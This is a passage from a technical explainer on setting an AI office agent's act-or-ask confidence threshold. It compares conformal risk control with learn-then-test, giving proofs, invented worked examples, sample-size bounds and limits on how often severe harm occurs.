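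1. Let λ′ be the smallest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. It exists because every loss is at most α at λ_max.
2. λ̂ is at least as high as λ′. When a threshold passes the rule, the calibration losses plus B total at most (n + 1)α. The new loss is at most B, so putting it in place of B cannot raise the total. The average of all n + 1 losses at λ̂ is therefore at most α, and λ′ is the smallest threshold for which that is true. When no threshold passes, λ̂ is λ_max, and nothing is higher.
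3. Because the loss is monotone, Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) ≤ Lₙ₊₁(λ′).
4. λ′ depends on the n + 1 cases but not on their order. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any one of them, so its expected loss at λ′ is the expected average of the n + 1 losses there, which is at most α.

Steps 3 and 4 together give E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α.

Only step 3 of the proof uses monotonicity. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof there into two parts. The first part shows that monotone losses make the rule stable, meaning that the threshold chosen without the new case does no more harm than the one chosen with it. The second shows that stability bounds the risk, whether or not the stability comes from monotonicity.

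Five cases with B = 10 and α = 4 illustrate the proof. Each case in turn is the new one, while the other four set the threshold. The budget is 5 × 4 = 20 points, and B uses 10, so the four calibration losses may total at most 10.

| Confidence in the new case | Weight of the harm | Threshold set by the other four | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.60 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
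| 0.60 | 10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

When the second case is the new one, the agent does serious harm, because nothing in the other four cases rules out a threshold of 0.60. But each case is equally likely to be the new one, so the average loss is 11/5 = 2.2, which is within the limit of 4.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* proves that this kind of check is exact. A rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases keeps the expected loss within α for all exchangeable cases if and only if the losses in such a table total at most (n + 1)α for every choice of the n + 1 cases.

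### The office agent's threshold

Suppose the company has 1,000 calibration cases and accepts an average loss of 0.5 points per case. With B = 100, a threshold passes if

(total loss + 100)/1,001 ≤ 0.5,

so the calibration losses may total at most 400.5 points. This allows four severe harms or 400 minor ones. It also allows a mixture, such as two severe harms, 15 serious ones and 50 minor ones. A fifth severe harm would bring the total to 500 and rule the threshold out.

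The designer can then compare thresholds. In this invented set of results, each row counts the harms the agent would have done by acting alone:

| λ | Actions taken alone | Severe | Serious | Minor | Total loss | (Total + 100)/1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 410 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 42 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 560 | 1 | 6 | 25 | 185 | 0.28 |
| 0.85 | 680 | 2 | 10 | 41 | 341 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 760 | 3 | 14 | 60 | 500 | 0.60 |

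Of these four thresholds, 0.85 is the lowest that passes. At 0.85, the agent would handle 680 of the 1,000 cases alone and ask for help in the other 320. A finer search between 0.80 and 0.85 might find a lower threshold that also passes. The total never increases as λ rises, so the search can repeatedly halve the interval.

The rule rejects a threshold of 0.80, even though the average loss in the calibration cases is exactly 0.5 there, which seems to meet the limit. This is because the rule adds the loss of one additional severe harm to the total. Without that addition, calibration would tend to select thresholds at which the past cases happened to go well.

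The same addition determines how many cases the company needs. Even if the agent did no harm in any calibration case, B/(n + 1) would have to be at most α, so

n ≥ B/α − 1.

For the office agent, this minimum is 100/0.5 − 1 = 199 cases. With 198, no threshold below the maximum can pass, so the agent has to ask every time. With exactly 199, a threshold passes only if the agent would have done no harm in any of them, so one memo sent in the wrong draft rules it out. Every further 200 cases allow one more severe harm, so 399 cases allow one and 999 allow four. Yu and colleagues have the same minimum with B = 1, so if α is below 1/(n + 1), their safeguard can only stop the agent before its first action.

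Reducing B can therefore be easier than collecting more cases. If the company took away the agent's access to medical records, kept a backup of its accounts and blocked large payments, the worst remaining harm might have a weight of 10. The minimum would then fall from 199 cases to 19. These safeguards must actually limit the harm, because the proof requires that the loss on a new case cannot exceed B. The absence of severe harm from the calibration set is not enough to show that the limit holds.

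Yeh and colleagues also let B vary with λ, which helps when cautious settings limit the worst possible loss. This doesn't help the office agent, because at any threshold below 1 it might still be very confident about a severe mistake. The bound therefore stays at 100 until the agent always asks.

### How much of the limit the rule uses

A rule that always asked would also satisfy the theorem, so it matters that conformal risk control is not needlessly cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that

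E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≥ α − 2B/(n + 1)

if the cases are independent draws from one source, the losses are never negative and no two losses drop at the same threshold.

The proof is similar to the earlier one. Let λ″ be the smallest threshold at which all n + 1 losses plus an extra B total at most (n + 1)α. Including the new case can only increase the total, so λ″ is at least as high as λ̂, and the new loss at λ̂ is at least as large as at λ″. Just below λ″, the n + 1 losses total more than (n + 1)α − B. At most one of them drops at λ″, by at most B, so they still total at least (n + 1)α − 2B. By exchangeability, the expected new loss at λ″ is the expected total divided by n + 1, so the expected new loss at λ̂ is at least α − 2B/(n + 1).

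The argument assumes that some threshold below λ″ fails. If the agent could act in every case and still pass, its risk may be anywhere between 0 and α.

With 1,000 cases, 2B/(n + 1) is about 0.2 for the office agent, so its expected loss is between 0.3 and 0.5. The rule could leave as much as 40% of the limit unused. With 10,000 cases, the expected loss is at least 0.48. For a yes-or-no loss, where B is 1, 2B/(n + 1) is only about 0.002 with 1,000 cases. Large weights can therefore make the agent ask for more help than it needs to when the calibration set is small.

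The condition about simultaneous drops also matters in practice. If a language model gives its confidence in round numbers, dozens of harmful cases may share a score of 0.9. The total then falls in one large step, and the lowest threshold that passes may leave much of the limit unused.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* recovers some of this slack. For each possible new case, its method calculates how much of the (n + 1)α budget the standard rule leaves unused and divides that amount equally among the n + 1 positions. In an image-classification test with 50 calibration cases and a limit of 15%, 500 rounds of this procedure raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and shrank the average prediction set from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

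The office agent would benefit much less. Sharing the remainder equally lets the loss in any one case rise by at most α, or 0.5 points, in each round, but switching from asking to acting could raise it by 100 points. The agent could therefore use the allowance only by acting at random in doubtful cases, with a probability of at most 0.5% after one round. Few companies would want an agent to decide at random whether to send medical records, even if the chance of sending them was small.

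### One calibration set can mislead

Like the coverage guarantee behind KnowNo, the theorem's guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the theorem has no parameter for how often a single calibration set produces a threshold with risk above α, so any one set may produce such a threshold.

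Suppose that, at some threshold, 1% of cases end in severe harm and there are no smaller harms. The risk is then 1 point per case, twice the office's limit. This threshold passes if the 1,000 calibration cases include four or fewer severe harms. The expected number is ten, but about 2.9% of calibration sets would contain four or fewer. A company that drew one of these sets would deploy an agent at least twice as harmful as it intended. This is consistent with the theorem, which only bounds the average risk across calibration sets.

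Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give two ways to limit such bad luck. The first uses Markov's inequality, which implies that the risk reaches α/δ with probability at most δ. For the office agent, this means at most a 5% chance that the risk is 10 points or more, which is a weak guarantee when the limit is 0.5. The second is to divide the calibration cases into parts, calibrate a threshold on each with a slightly larger correction, and use the highest. Three parts are enough to keep the risk at or below 2.72α, or about 1.36 points, with a probability of at least 95%. The cases must be independent, and monotonicity is essential because it makes the highest threshold at least as safe as the other two.

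### Scoring a set of permitted actions

The act-or-ask loss depends only on the action the agent would take. Another design calibrates a set of permitted actions, which contains every action whose confidence is above λ. The agent may take any action in the set, and it asks for help if the set is empty. The loss is the severity weight of the most harmful action in the set. Raising λ can only remove actions, so the largest severity weight cannot increase, and this loss is monotone too.

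The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues similarly derives monotonicity from nested sets, although its larger sets are safer. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), a method for routing decisions between a primary language model and a guardian model or a person, also defines its loss over subsets of the possible actions.

Suppose an invoice arrives with an email saying the supplier has a new account number. The agent assigns 0.70 confidence to paying the account on file, 0.20 to paying it from the wrong budget and 0.10 to paying the new account, which belongs to a fraudster. At λ = 0.05, the permitted set contains all three actions, so the set's loss is 100. The act-or-ask loss is 0 because the agent would pay the account on file.

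Scoring by the worst member therefore penalizes the agent for mistakes it would not make. Calibration then sets a higher threshold, so the agent asks for help more often. Labellers also have to judge several actions per case instead of one.

In return, the bound holds however the agent chooses within the set. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* proves more generally that bounding the expected loss of the worst action in a set also bounds the expected loss of any choice from it, even one made after seeing the data. The company could replace the model that picks among the permitted actions without recalibrating, as long as the confidence scores that define the set stay the same. For an agent whose way of choosing doesn't change, the act-or-ask loss is better because it leads to fewer unnecessary requests for help.

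### When a higher threshold does more harm

The act-or-ask loss can stop being monotone if λ also changes which action the agent proposes. Suppose someone asks the office agent to free up space on a shared drive, and the agent picks the plan that frees the most space among those with confidence above λ. One plan, with a confidence of 0.75, moves an old project to an archive, which frees 40 gigabytes and does no harm. Another, with a confidence of 0.85, frees 10 gigabytes by deleting what looks like a duplicate folder, but the folder holds the only copy of the company's accounts.

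At λ = 0.70, the agent moves the project and the loss is 0. At λ = 0.80, the archive plan no longer qualifies, so the agent deletes the accounts and the loss is 100. At λ = 0.90, the agent asks and the loss is 0. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 therefore causes the harm. Scoring the permitted set by its worst member would restore monotonicity, because the loss would be 100 at both 0.70 and 0.80.

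This problem arises in *Conformal Policy Control*, where a parameter changes the distribution of an agent's actions and the expected loss need not fall as the parameter becomes more cautious. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) has a similar problem in a setting where people choose from options narrowed down by a system. Under one of the paper's assumptions, its method can control only an upper bound on the harm, and that bound is not monotone, so conformal risk control doesn't apply to it directly.

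Retries can cause the same problem. If an agent reconsiders and tries another action when its proposal falls below the threshold, λ affects what it does next. Yu and colleagues warn that retries, warnings and prompt edits before the agent stops can all change its later actions. Records of an agent running without a safeguard then don't show what the safeguarded agent would have done, so the designer has to collect new records with the retries included.

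The loss can also stop being monotone if it gives credit for repairs. An agent might pay a supplier twice, notice the mistake and recall the second payment. A higher threshold could stop the agent after the second payment but before the recall, leaving the company worse off. Yu and colleagues count a harmful event even if the agent later repairs the damage, so letting the agent continue can never lower the loss.

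Angelopoulos and colleagues gave a counterexample in their original paper showing that the theorem can fail without monotonicity. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, work out how badly it can fail. In the example, there are m thresholds below the most cautious one. For every case, the loss at each of these m thresholds is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the losses at the other thresholds. The risk at each is therefore p, which is above α. The loss at the most cautious threshold is always 0, so it is the only acceptable choice.

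The rule takes the lowest threshold that passes. Let q be the probability that one of the bad thresholds passes by luck. All m of them fail with probability (1 − q)ᵐ, and otherwise the rule selects one whose true risk is p. The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ).

With p = 0.5, α = 0.3 and 20 calibration cases, a bad threshold passes if it causes harm in at most five cases, so q is about 2.1%. With ten bad thresholds the expected loss is 0.09, still below α. With 100 it is 0.44, and with 1,000 it is practically 0.5. The more thresholds the designer tries, the more likely a bad one is to pass by chance. A monotone loss rules this out, because if a threshold is harmful in a given case, every lower threshold is harmful in that case too.

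More calibration data also helps. With 100 calibration cases instead of 20, a bad threshold would pass about once in 60,000 attempts, and the expected loss with 100 bad thresholds would be below 0.001. More generally, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that for independent cases the rule's expected loss exceeds α by at most order B√(log m/n), and that the excess can be this large in the worst case.

For the office agent, this bound is too loose to be useful. With 1,000 cases, 100 thresholds and B = 100, the formula allows the risk to exceed a limit of 0.5 by 5.6 points. Reducing that excess to 0.5 would take about 127,000 cases, and the risk could still be twice the limit. When severe harm is weighted heavily, a designer should therefore either keep λ from influencing what the agent proposes or use learn-then-test, which does not require a monotone loss.

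## Setting the threshold with learn-then-test

Learn-then-test is a calibration method based on hypothesis testing. It treats a threshold as unsafe until the calibration cases provide strong evidence that its risk is at most α. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, designed it for any loss, including losses that sometimes rise when the threshold is raised. It has four steps:

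1. List the candidate thresholds λ₁, …, λ_N before looking at their calibration losses.
2. For each candidate, test the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. The result is a p-value, which is small when the observed losses would be surprisingly low for a threshold with a risk above α.
3. Correct for the number of tests, so that the probability of certifying even one threshold whose risk exceeds α is at most δ.
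4. Use any of the certified thresholds. If there are none, the agent always asks.

If R(λ) is the risk of an agent that uses a fixed threshold λ, the guarantee for the chosen threshold λ̂ is

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The choice in step 4 can reuse the calibration data, because the guarantee covers all the certified thresholds at once. The office agent's company would choose the lowest certified threshold, which leads to the fewest help requests. The calibration cases must be independent draws from one source, not merely exchangeable.

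### From losses to p-values

A p-value is valid if, when the risk exceeds α, the probability that the p-value is at most u is no more than u, for every u between 0 and 1. A threshold whose risk exceeds α therefore has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less.

To calculate one, divide every loss by B, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Let a = α/B be the rescaled limit and r the rescaled average loss in the n calibration cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives

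p = exp(−2n(a − r)²) if r < a, and p = 1 otherwise.

Suppose the company picks a single threshold in advance, sets δ at 0.05 and finds that the agent would have done no harm in any calibration case. With α = 0.5 and B = 100, a is 0.005 and r is 0. For p to be at most 0.05, n must be at least ln 20/(2 × 0.005²), or about 59,900 cases.

That is far more than the evidence requires. Hoeffding's inequality allows for losses that vary as widely as possible, such as 0 in half of the cases and 100 in the other half. But when the average loss is around half a point, nearly all the losses must be close to 0, so their average is much more predictable. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is the smaller of two quantities:

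- exp(−n·h(r, a)), where h(r, a) = r ln(r/a) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − a)), for r below a;
- e × P(Bin(n, a) ≤ ⌈nr⌉), where e ≈ 2.718 and Bin(n, a) is the number of severe harms in n cases if each case has probability a of ending in one.

If r is at or above a, p is 1. If the agent did no harm, the first quantity is (1 − a)ⁿ. For the office agent this is 0.995ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 at 598 cases.

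No valid test can certify a threshold with fewer than 598 cases. If slightly more than 0.5% of cases end in severe harm and the rest are harmless, the risk is just above the limit, but the chance of seeing no harm in 597 cases is still just over 5%. A test that certified the threshold on that result would wrongly certify it more often than the 5% allowed.

With 1,000 calibration cases, a threshold passes the Hoeffding–Bentkus test if its total loss is at most 66 points, such as six serious harms and six minor ones. A threshold with a single severe harm has a p-value of 0.091 and fails, whereas conformal risk control would accept up to four severe harms. The company would need 1,147 cases to certify a threshold with one severe harm and no other losses.

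The company could also accept a higher failure probability. With δ = 0.10, the 1,000 cases could include 106 points of loss, so a threshold with one severe harm would pass. But the company has to choose δ before it sees the results. Raising δ afterwards to make a threshold pass would invalidate the guarantee.

### Testing more than one threshold

Testing many thresholds at δ = 0.05 requires a correction. If 100 thresholds were all too risky and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one passed.

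The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies a threshold only if its p-value is at most δ/N. Each risky threshold then passes with a probability of at most δ/N, so the chance that any of them passes is at most δ. For the office agent's four thresholds, this lowers the cut-off for p from 0.05 to 0.0125:

| λ | Actions taken alone | Severe harms | Total loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
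| 0.95 | 410 | 0 | 42 | 0.029 |
| 0.90 | 560 | 1 | 185 | 0.27 |
| 0.85 | 680 | 2 | 341 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 760 | 3 | 500 | 1 |

None of the thresholds passes, so the agent would have to ask every time. The correction reduces the allowed loss in 1,000 cases from 66 points to 13. With 100 candidate thresholds, even a threshold that did no harm would need 1,517 cases to pass.

Fixed-sequence testing is usually better. The designer orders the thresholds before seeing the data, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. For the office agent, the natural order is from the most cautious threshold down. Here 0.95 passes and 0.90 fails, so the agent uses 0.95 and acts alone in 410 of 1,000 cases.

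This needs no further correction because the thresholds are tested in order. The procedure cannot certify any threshold whose risk exceeds α without certifying the first such threshold in the sequence, and the probability of that is at most δ. Adding candidates between 0.95 and 0.90 therefore doesn't require stricter tests, and one of them might pass. If the average losses stayed the same in a larger calibration set, 0.90 would pass with 2,300 cases and 0.85 with roughly 9,000.

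When the loss isn't monotone, stopping at the first failure can miss a lower threshold that would pass. The agent that tidies a shared drive did no harm at 0.70, deleted the company's accounts at 0.80 and asked for help at 0.90. If many cases followed that pattern, a sequence starting at 0.95 would stop near 0.80 without testing 0.70. The designer can instead start sequences at several points and divide δ between them. With two sequences, each gets 0.025, and a threshold with no observed harm needs 736 cases to pass instead of 598.

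Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe sequential graphical testing, which gives each threshold a share of δ and redistributes that share to neighbouring thresholds once the threshold is certified. They used it to limit two error rates in an image-recognition system, with δ set at 10%. The system exceeded the limits in 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data, the full failure rate that δ allows. They had less success with an alternative that bounds the risk at every threshold simultaneously. In one application, it remained very conservative until the calibration set had around 100,000 cases.

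### Two different guarantees

Both methods limit risk to α, but in different senses. For the office agent with 1,000 calibration cases, the difference looks like this:

| | Conformal risk control | Learn-then-test, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| What is at most α | The risk averaged over calibration sets | The risk of the chosen threshold, for at least 95% of calibration sets |
| Cases needed if the agent does no harm | 199 | 598 |
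| Loss allowed in 1,000 cases | 400 points | 66 points |
| Threshold chosen from the four | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Help requests per 1,000 cases | 320 | 590 |

Under the second guarantee, the agent asks for help 270 more times per 1,000 cases, but the company is much less likely to deploy a harmful agent because of a lucky calibration set. The threshold at which 1% of cases end in severe harm passed conformal risk control with about 2.9% of calibration sets. It can pass learn-then-test only if none of the 1,000 calibration cases ends in severe harm, which happens with about 0.004% of calibration sets.

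An experiment in *Conformal Risk Control* shows how close the average loss can be to the limit when only the average is guaranteed. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a tumour-detection model on 1,000 images with a limit of 0.1 and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The average loss was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The loss must therefore have exceeded 0.1 on many splits, although part of the variation comes from measuring it on only 781 test images.

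The 95% in learn-then-test describes the procedure before the company draws its calibration set. Afterwards, the company cannot tell from the results whether it has one of the unlucky 5%. If it does, the guarantee says nothing about how far the risk exceeds α. In principle it could be as high as B, so the guarantee alone bounds the average risk over calibration sets only by

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.475 points,

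which is eleven times the limit. The true average should be far lower, because very harmful thresholds hardly ever pass. Still, neither guarantee implies the other.

A company that wants to limit both the average risk and the risk of the chosen threshold can use learn-then-test with stricter settings. The average risk over calibration sets is at most α + δB, as long as the agent always asks when no threshold passes. If the company tests against a limit of 0.25 points with δ = 0.25%, the average risk is at most 0.25 + 0.0025 × 100 = 0.5. The chosen threshold also has a risk of at most 0.25 for 99.75% of calibration sets. With fixed-sequence testing, this requires at least 2,394 cases.

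### Limiting several risks at once

Conformal risk control can enforce several limits at once if all the losses fall as the threshold rises. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrate a threshold for each risk separately and use the highest. That threshold is at least as cautious as each risk requires, so every risk stays within its limit. The office could use this method to set separate limits on financial losses and leaks of personal data. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* extends its less conservative method to several risks and to a continuous range of severity levels.

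This approach fails when the company also wants to limit the help rate, the share of cases in which the agent asks for help. Raising the threshold reduces harm but increases help requests, so the highest threshold gives the highest help rate.

Learn-then-test can limit both risks. For each threshold, the hypothesis becomes that at least one risk exceeds its limit, and the p-value is the largest of the p-values for the separate risks. If the hypothesis is true, at least one of those separate p-values belongs to a risk that exceeds its limit, and that p-value is valid. The largest p-value is at least as large, so it is valid too, and δ does not have to be divided between the risks.

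Suppose the company wants a severe-harm frequency of at most 0.5% and a help rate of at most 50%. Severe harm and help requests are both yes-or-no outcomes, so it can use exact binomial probabilities for the p-values, without the factor e:

| λ | Severe harms | p for severe harm | Help requests | p for help rate | Larger p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.007 | 590 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.040 | 440 | below 0.001 | 0.040 |
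| 0.85 | 2 | 0.12 | 320 | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 0.26 | 240 | below 0.001 | 0.26 |

The exact test is stronger than the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, so one severe harm in 1,000 cases is now acceptable. Only the 0.90 threshold has a p-value below 0.05. But fixed-sequence testing starts at the highest threshold, 0.95, and stops there because the agent asks too often. The Bonferroni correction wouldn't certify 0.90 either, because its p-value of 0.040 is above 0.0125. The company could have certified 0.90 by testing it first, but it isn't allowed to choose the order after seeing these results.

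It can choose the order using other data. Split fixed-sequence testing, another procedure in *Learn then Test*, sets aside part of the calibration set to find promising settings and tests them on the rest. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, developed this idea further for systems with many settings and goals:

1. On the first part of the data, estimate every risk the designer wants to limit and every other cost the designer wants to keep low.
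2. Keep the settings on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other setting beats on every measure.
3. Put these settings in order, starting with the one whose estimated p-value is lowest.
4. Run fixed-sequence testing on the second part of the data.
5. Among the certified settings, choose the one with the lowest remaining cost.

Step 2 may eliminate nothing when there is only one threshold and reducing harm means asking for help more often. It becomes useful when there are several thresholds. An office agent with separate thresholds for sending, paying and deleting, and 20 possible values for each, would have 8,000 combinations. With many of them, the agent would both cause more harm and ask for help more often than it would with another combination.

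Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues evaluated Pareto testing on a language model with three settings that make it faster but less accurate, which gave 6,480 combinations. On five text-classification tasks, they looked for the combination that needed the least computation while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit, with δ set at 10%. Pareto testing found combinations that needed less computation than those found by other methods with the same guarantee, including split fixed-sequence testing. Methods that didn't correct for multiple tests exceeded the limit more often than δ allowed. In another experiment, the model could decline to answer, and the researchers minimised both the amount of computation and the share of questions it declined. That share is the closest equivalent in their work to an agent's help rate.

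However, splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the final test. If the office divides its 1,000 cases equally, the second half has 500. Even if none of them ends in severe harm, the p-value for a limit of 0.5% is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.08, so no threshold can pass. The company would have to leave at least 598 cases for the test.

The order of testing still matters when there are many settings, which is the reason *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) gives for using Pareto testing. *MultiRisk* (2025) instead sets thresholds one after another, for problems in which a loss rises with one threshold and falls with another. It can handle any number of limits.

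### Limiting harm per action taken alone

The limits so far apply to the average harm over all cases, including those in which the agent asks for help. A company might prefer to limit the average harm per action the agent takes alone. That average isn't monotone in the threshold. If a higher threshold turns 100 harmless actions into help requests and prevents no harm, the same total harm is divided among fewer actions, so the average rises.

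Angelopoulos and colleagues handle the yes-or-no version of this problem by calculating p-values only from the cases in which the model gives an answer. If we apply this method to the office agent with a limit of 0.5 points per autonomous action, none of the four thresholds can pass. At 0.95 and 0.90, the agent acts alone in only 410 and 560 cases, fewer than the minimum of 598. At 0.85, the average loss per autonomous action is 341/680, just above 0.5, and at 0.80 it is 0.66. On the same data, the threshold that conformal risk control selected met the limit per case but slightly exceeded it per action.

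An ordinary expected loss can express the same limit. An autonomous action still scores the severity weight of the harm it does, but a help request scores α instead of 0. The expected loss is then at most α exactly when the average harm per autonomous action is at most α. The new loss is not monotone because turning a harmless action into a help request raises it from 0 to α.

### Extending conformal risk control to non-monotone losses

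The oldest fix is to make the loss monotone. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any higher one, then apply the usual rule. The guarantee holds, but the agent is penalised at one threshold for harm it would do only at a higher one. In the shared-drive case, the loss at 0.70 would become 100 because of the deletion at 0.80. Adjusting the average loss this way, instead of each individual loss, is less cautious, but they prove the guarantee only as the number of calibration cases grows without limit.

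*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* instead allows for some instability. Suppose choosing each case's threshold without that case raises the average loss by at most β, compared with a reference rule that uses all the cases. Calibrating the reference rule to a limit of α − β then keeps the expected loss within α. In practice β is unknown, so the paper estimates it by resampling the calibration set. It does not prove that this estimate is reliable, leaving that to future work.

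In one experiment, an image classifier could abstain, and the goal was 90% accuracy on the images it classified. With 1,000 calibration images, the estimate of β was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above with it. Learn-then-test with δ = 0.1 was much more conservative, and its results varied more between samples.

Large severity weights can make calibration less stable. At a threshold of 0.80, the office agent's total loss is 500 points, which is too high. Removing one of the three severe cases from the calibration set lowers the total to 400, so (400 + 100)/1,000 = 0.5 and the threshold passes. A single case therefore determines whether the agent uses 0.85 or 0.80. This instability doesn't weaken the guarantee for a monotone loss, but for other losses β has to cover the effect of such jumps.

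Aldirawi and colleagues avoid estimating stability. For a list of m thresholds and independent calibration cases, they lower the limit from α to α − D, where

D = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

The expected loss is then at most α if the most cautious threshold meets the lower limit. They tested this on an object-detection system with losses between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.33, 2,500 calibration images and 200 thresholds. The average test loss exceeded the limit in 48% of 3,000 random splits with the standard rule, 2% with the monotone version of the loss and 1% with their correction. The monotone version kept an average of 12.6 detections per image, compared with 8.7 for the correction and 5.1 for the standard rule.

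The correction is unsuitable for the office agent. With 100 thresholds, D uses up the entire limit of 0.5 points until there are about 127,000 cases. This is because the proof relies on the plain Hoeffding inequality, which also made the first p-value weak. Aldirawi and colleagues offer a refinement for losses that vary little. If the agent does no harm, learn-then-test needs only 4,234 cases, even with a Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds and the stricter settings that also bound the average risk.

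*Conformal Policy Control* also extends conformal risk control to bounded losses that aren't monotone. In a test on medical question answering, its method limited the share of false claims while keeping more of the true ones than existing methods did.

### Choosing a method

The number of calibration cases may determine which method to use. With 199 to 597 cases, only conformal risk control can let the office agent act alone. From 598 cases, learn-then-test can too, but with so few cases it does so only if they show almost no harm.

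When there is enough data for both methods, the choice between them depends partly on who bears the consequences of an unlucky calibration set. A software company that calibrates an agent separately for each of 1,000 client offices may care mainly about the average harm across them, which conformal risk control limits. But each office has only one agent and one calibration set. If its agent turns out to be twice as harmful as promised, the other offices' better luck doesn't help it, so it has good reason to want learn-then-test.

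Conformal risk control is the simpler choice for the act-or-ask loss, which is monotone, and for several limits that are all easier to meet at a higher threshold. Learn-then-test is better for a limit on harm per autonomous action, or for joint limits on harm and help requests. It is also safer when retries or changes to the agent's proposal make the loss non-monotone, unless the losses are small and smooth enough that a stability correction is negligible. The standard learn-then-test p-values don't directly apply if the calibration cases are exchangeable but not independent.

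Reducing the worst possible harm can matter more than which method is used. With the safeguards that lower B from 100 to 10, learn-then-test would need only 59 cases if the agent did no harm. With 1,000 cases, it would allow a total loss of 350 points instead of 66. If every severe harm became a serious one, the total loss at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from 500 points to 230. All four thresholds would then pass under either method, and the agent could act alone in at least 760 of 1,000 cases.

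## What a limit on expected loss says about severe harm

The office agent's risk limit is an average loss of 0.5 points per case. The company will also want to know how often the agent may cause harm of the highest severity class, such as leaking medical records or deleting the only copy of the accounts. The severe-harm frequency, f, is the share of cases in which this happens. A limit on expected loss puts an upper bound on f.

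### From points to a frequency

Each severe harm adds w points, its severity weight, and no case has a negative loss. Severe harm alone therefore contributes wf points to the expected loss, so wf ≤ E[L] ≤ α, and

f ≤ α/w.

This is a case of Markov's inequality. For the office agent, the frequency of severe harm is at most 0.5/100 = 0.5%, or one case in 200. Conformal risk control applies this limit to the frequency averaged over calibration sets, while learn-then-test applies it to the frequency at the chosen threshold for at least 95% of calibration sets.

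The bound is tight when the agent does no smaller harm, because severe harm then uses the whole limit. Otherwise the classes share it, and very different agents can have the same expected loss:

| Severe harms | Serious harms | Minor harms | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5 |
| none | 5% | none | 0.5 |
| none | none | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.2% | 1% | 20% | 0.5 |

The agent in the first row does severe harm in five of 1,000 cases. The agent in the third row makes a minor mistake, such as sending an old draft, in half of its cases. If a company finds the first agent intolerable and the third only annoying, it has either set the weight for severe harm too low or needs a separate limit on severe harm, which an agent cannot meet by making fewer minor mistakes.

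Li and Yu (2026) observed this kind of trade-off in medicine. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, they compared two ways of choosing a clinical action from the same classifier's output on chest X-rays. One was an existing method designed to keep worst-case loss low. The other added a penalty for taking no action when the patient probably had a disease. Over ten calibration splits, the penalty cut the share of diseased patients who received no action from 4.68% to 0.54%, but raised the average loss from 0.391 to 1.181. Anyone choosing by average loss would have picked the existing method, even though it made almost nine times as many severe errors.

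Markov's inequality can also be very loose. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) calibrated an object-detection system with losses between 0 and 1 and looked for a loss that 90% of images would stay below. Using Markov's inequality to convert a guarantee about the average loss gave 0.968, which is close to no guarantee, while working directly from the sorted losses gave 0.166. The conversion is loose because it has to allow for an average made up of a few large losses, even when the average is made up of many small ones.

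### Why a larger weight doesn't save data

Suppose the company wants a severe-harm frequency of at most 0.1%. The formula suggests an easy way to get it: keep α at 0.5 and raise the weight from 100 to 500. But the largest weight is also B, the maximum loss, and conformal risk control needs at least B/α − 1 calibration cases. If p is the target frequency, then α = pw, and with B = w the minimum is

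n ≥ w/(pw) − 1 = 1/p − 1.

The weight cancels out. A target of 0.1% takes 999 cases whether severe harm weighs 100 points or a million.

This follows from the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 0.1%, the threshold must be at least as high as the agent's confidence in its most confident severe mistake on those cases. The new case can end in severe harm only if the agent makes a severe mistake on it with even more confidence, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 1,000.

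Learn-then-test needs more cases, about ln(1/δ)/p, because (1 − p)ⁿ has to be at most δ. When δ is 0.05, that is roughly 3/p cases.

| Target frequency | Cases needed, on average over calibration sets | Cases needed, with 95% confidence | Chance of severe harm in 1,000 cases at this frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 199 | 598 | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 63% |
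| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 9.5% |

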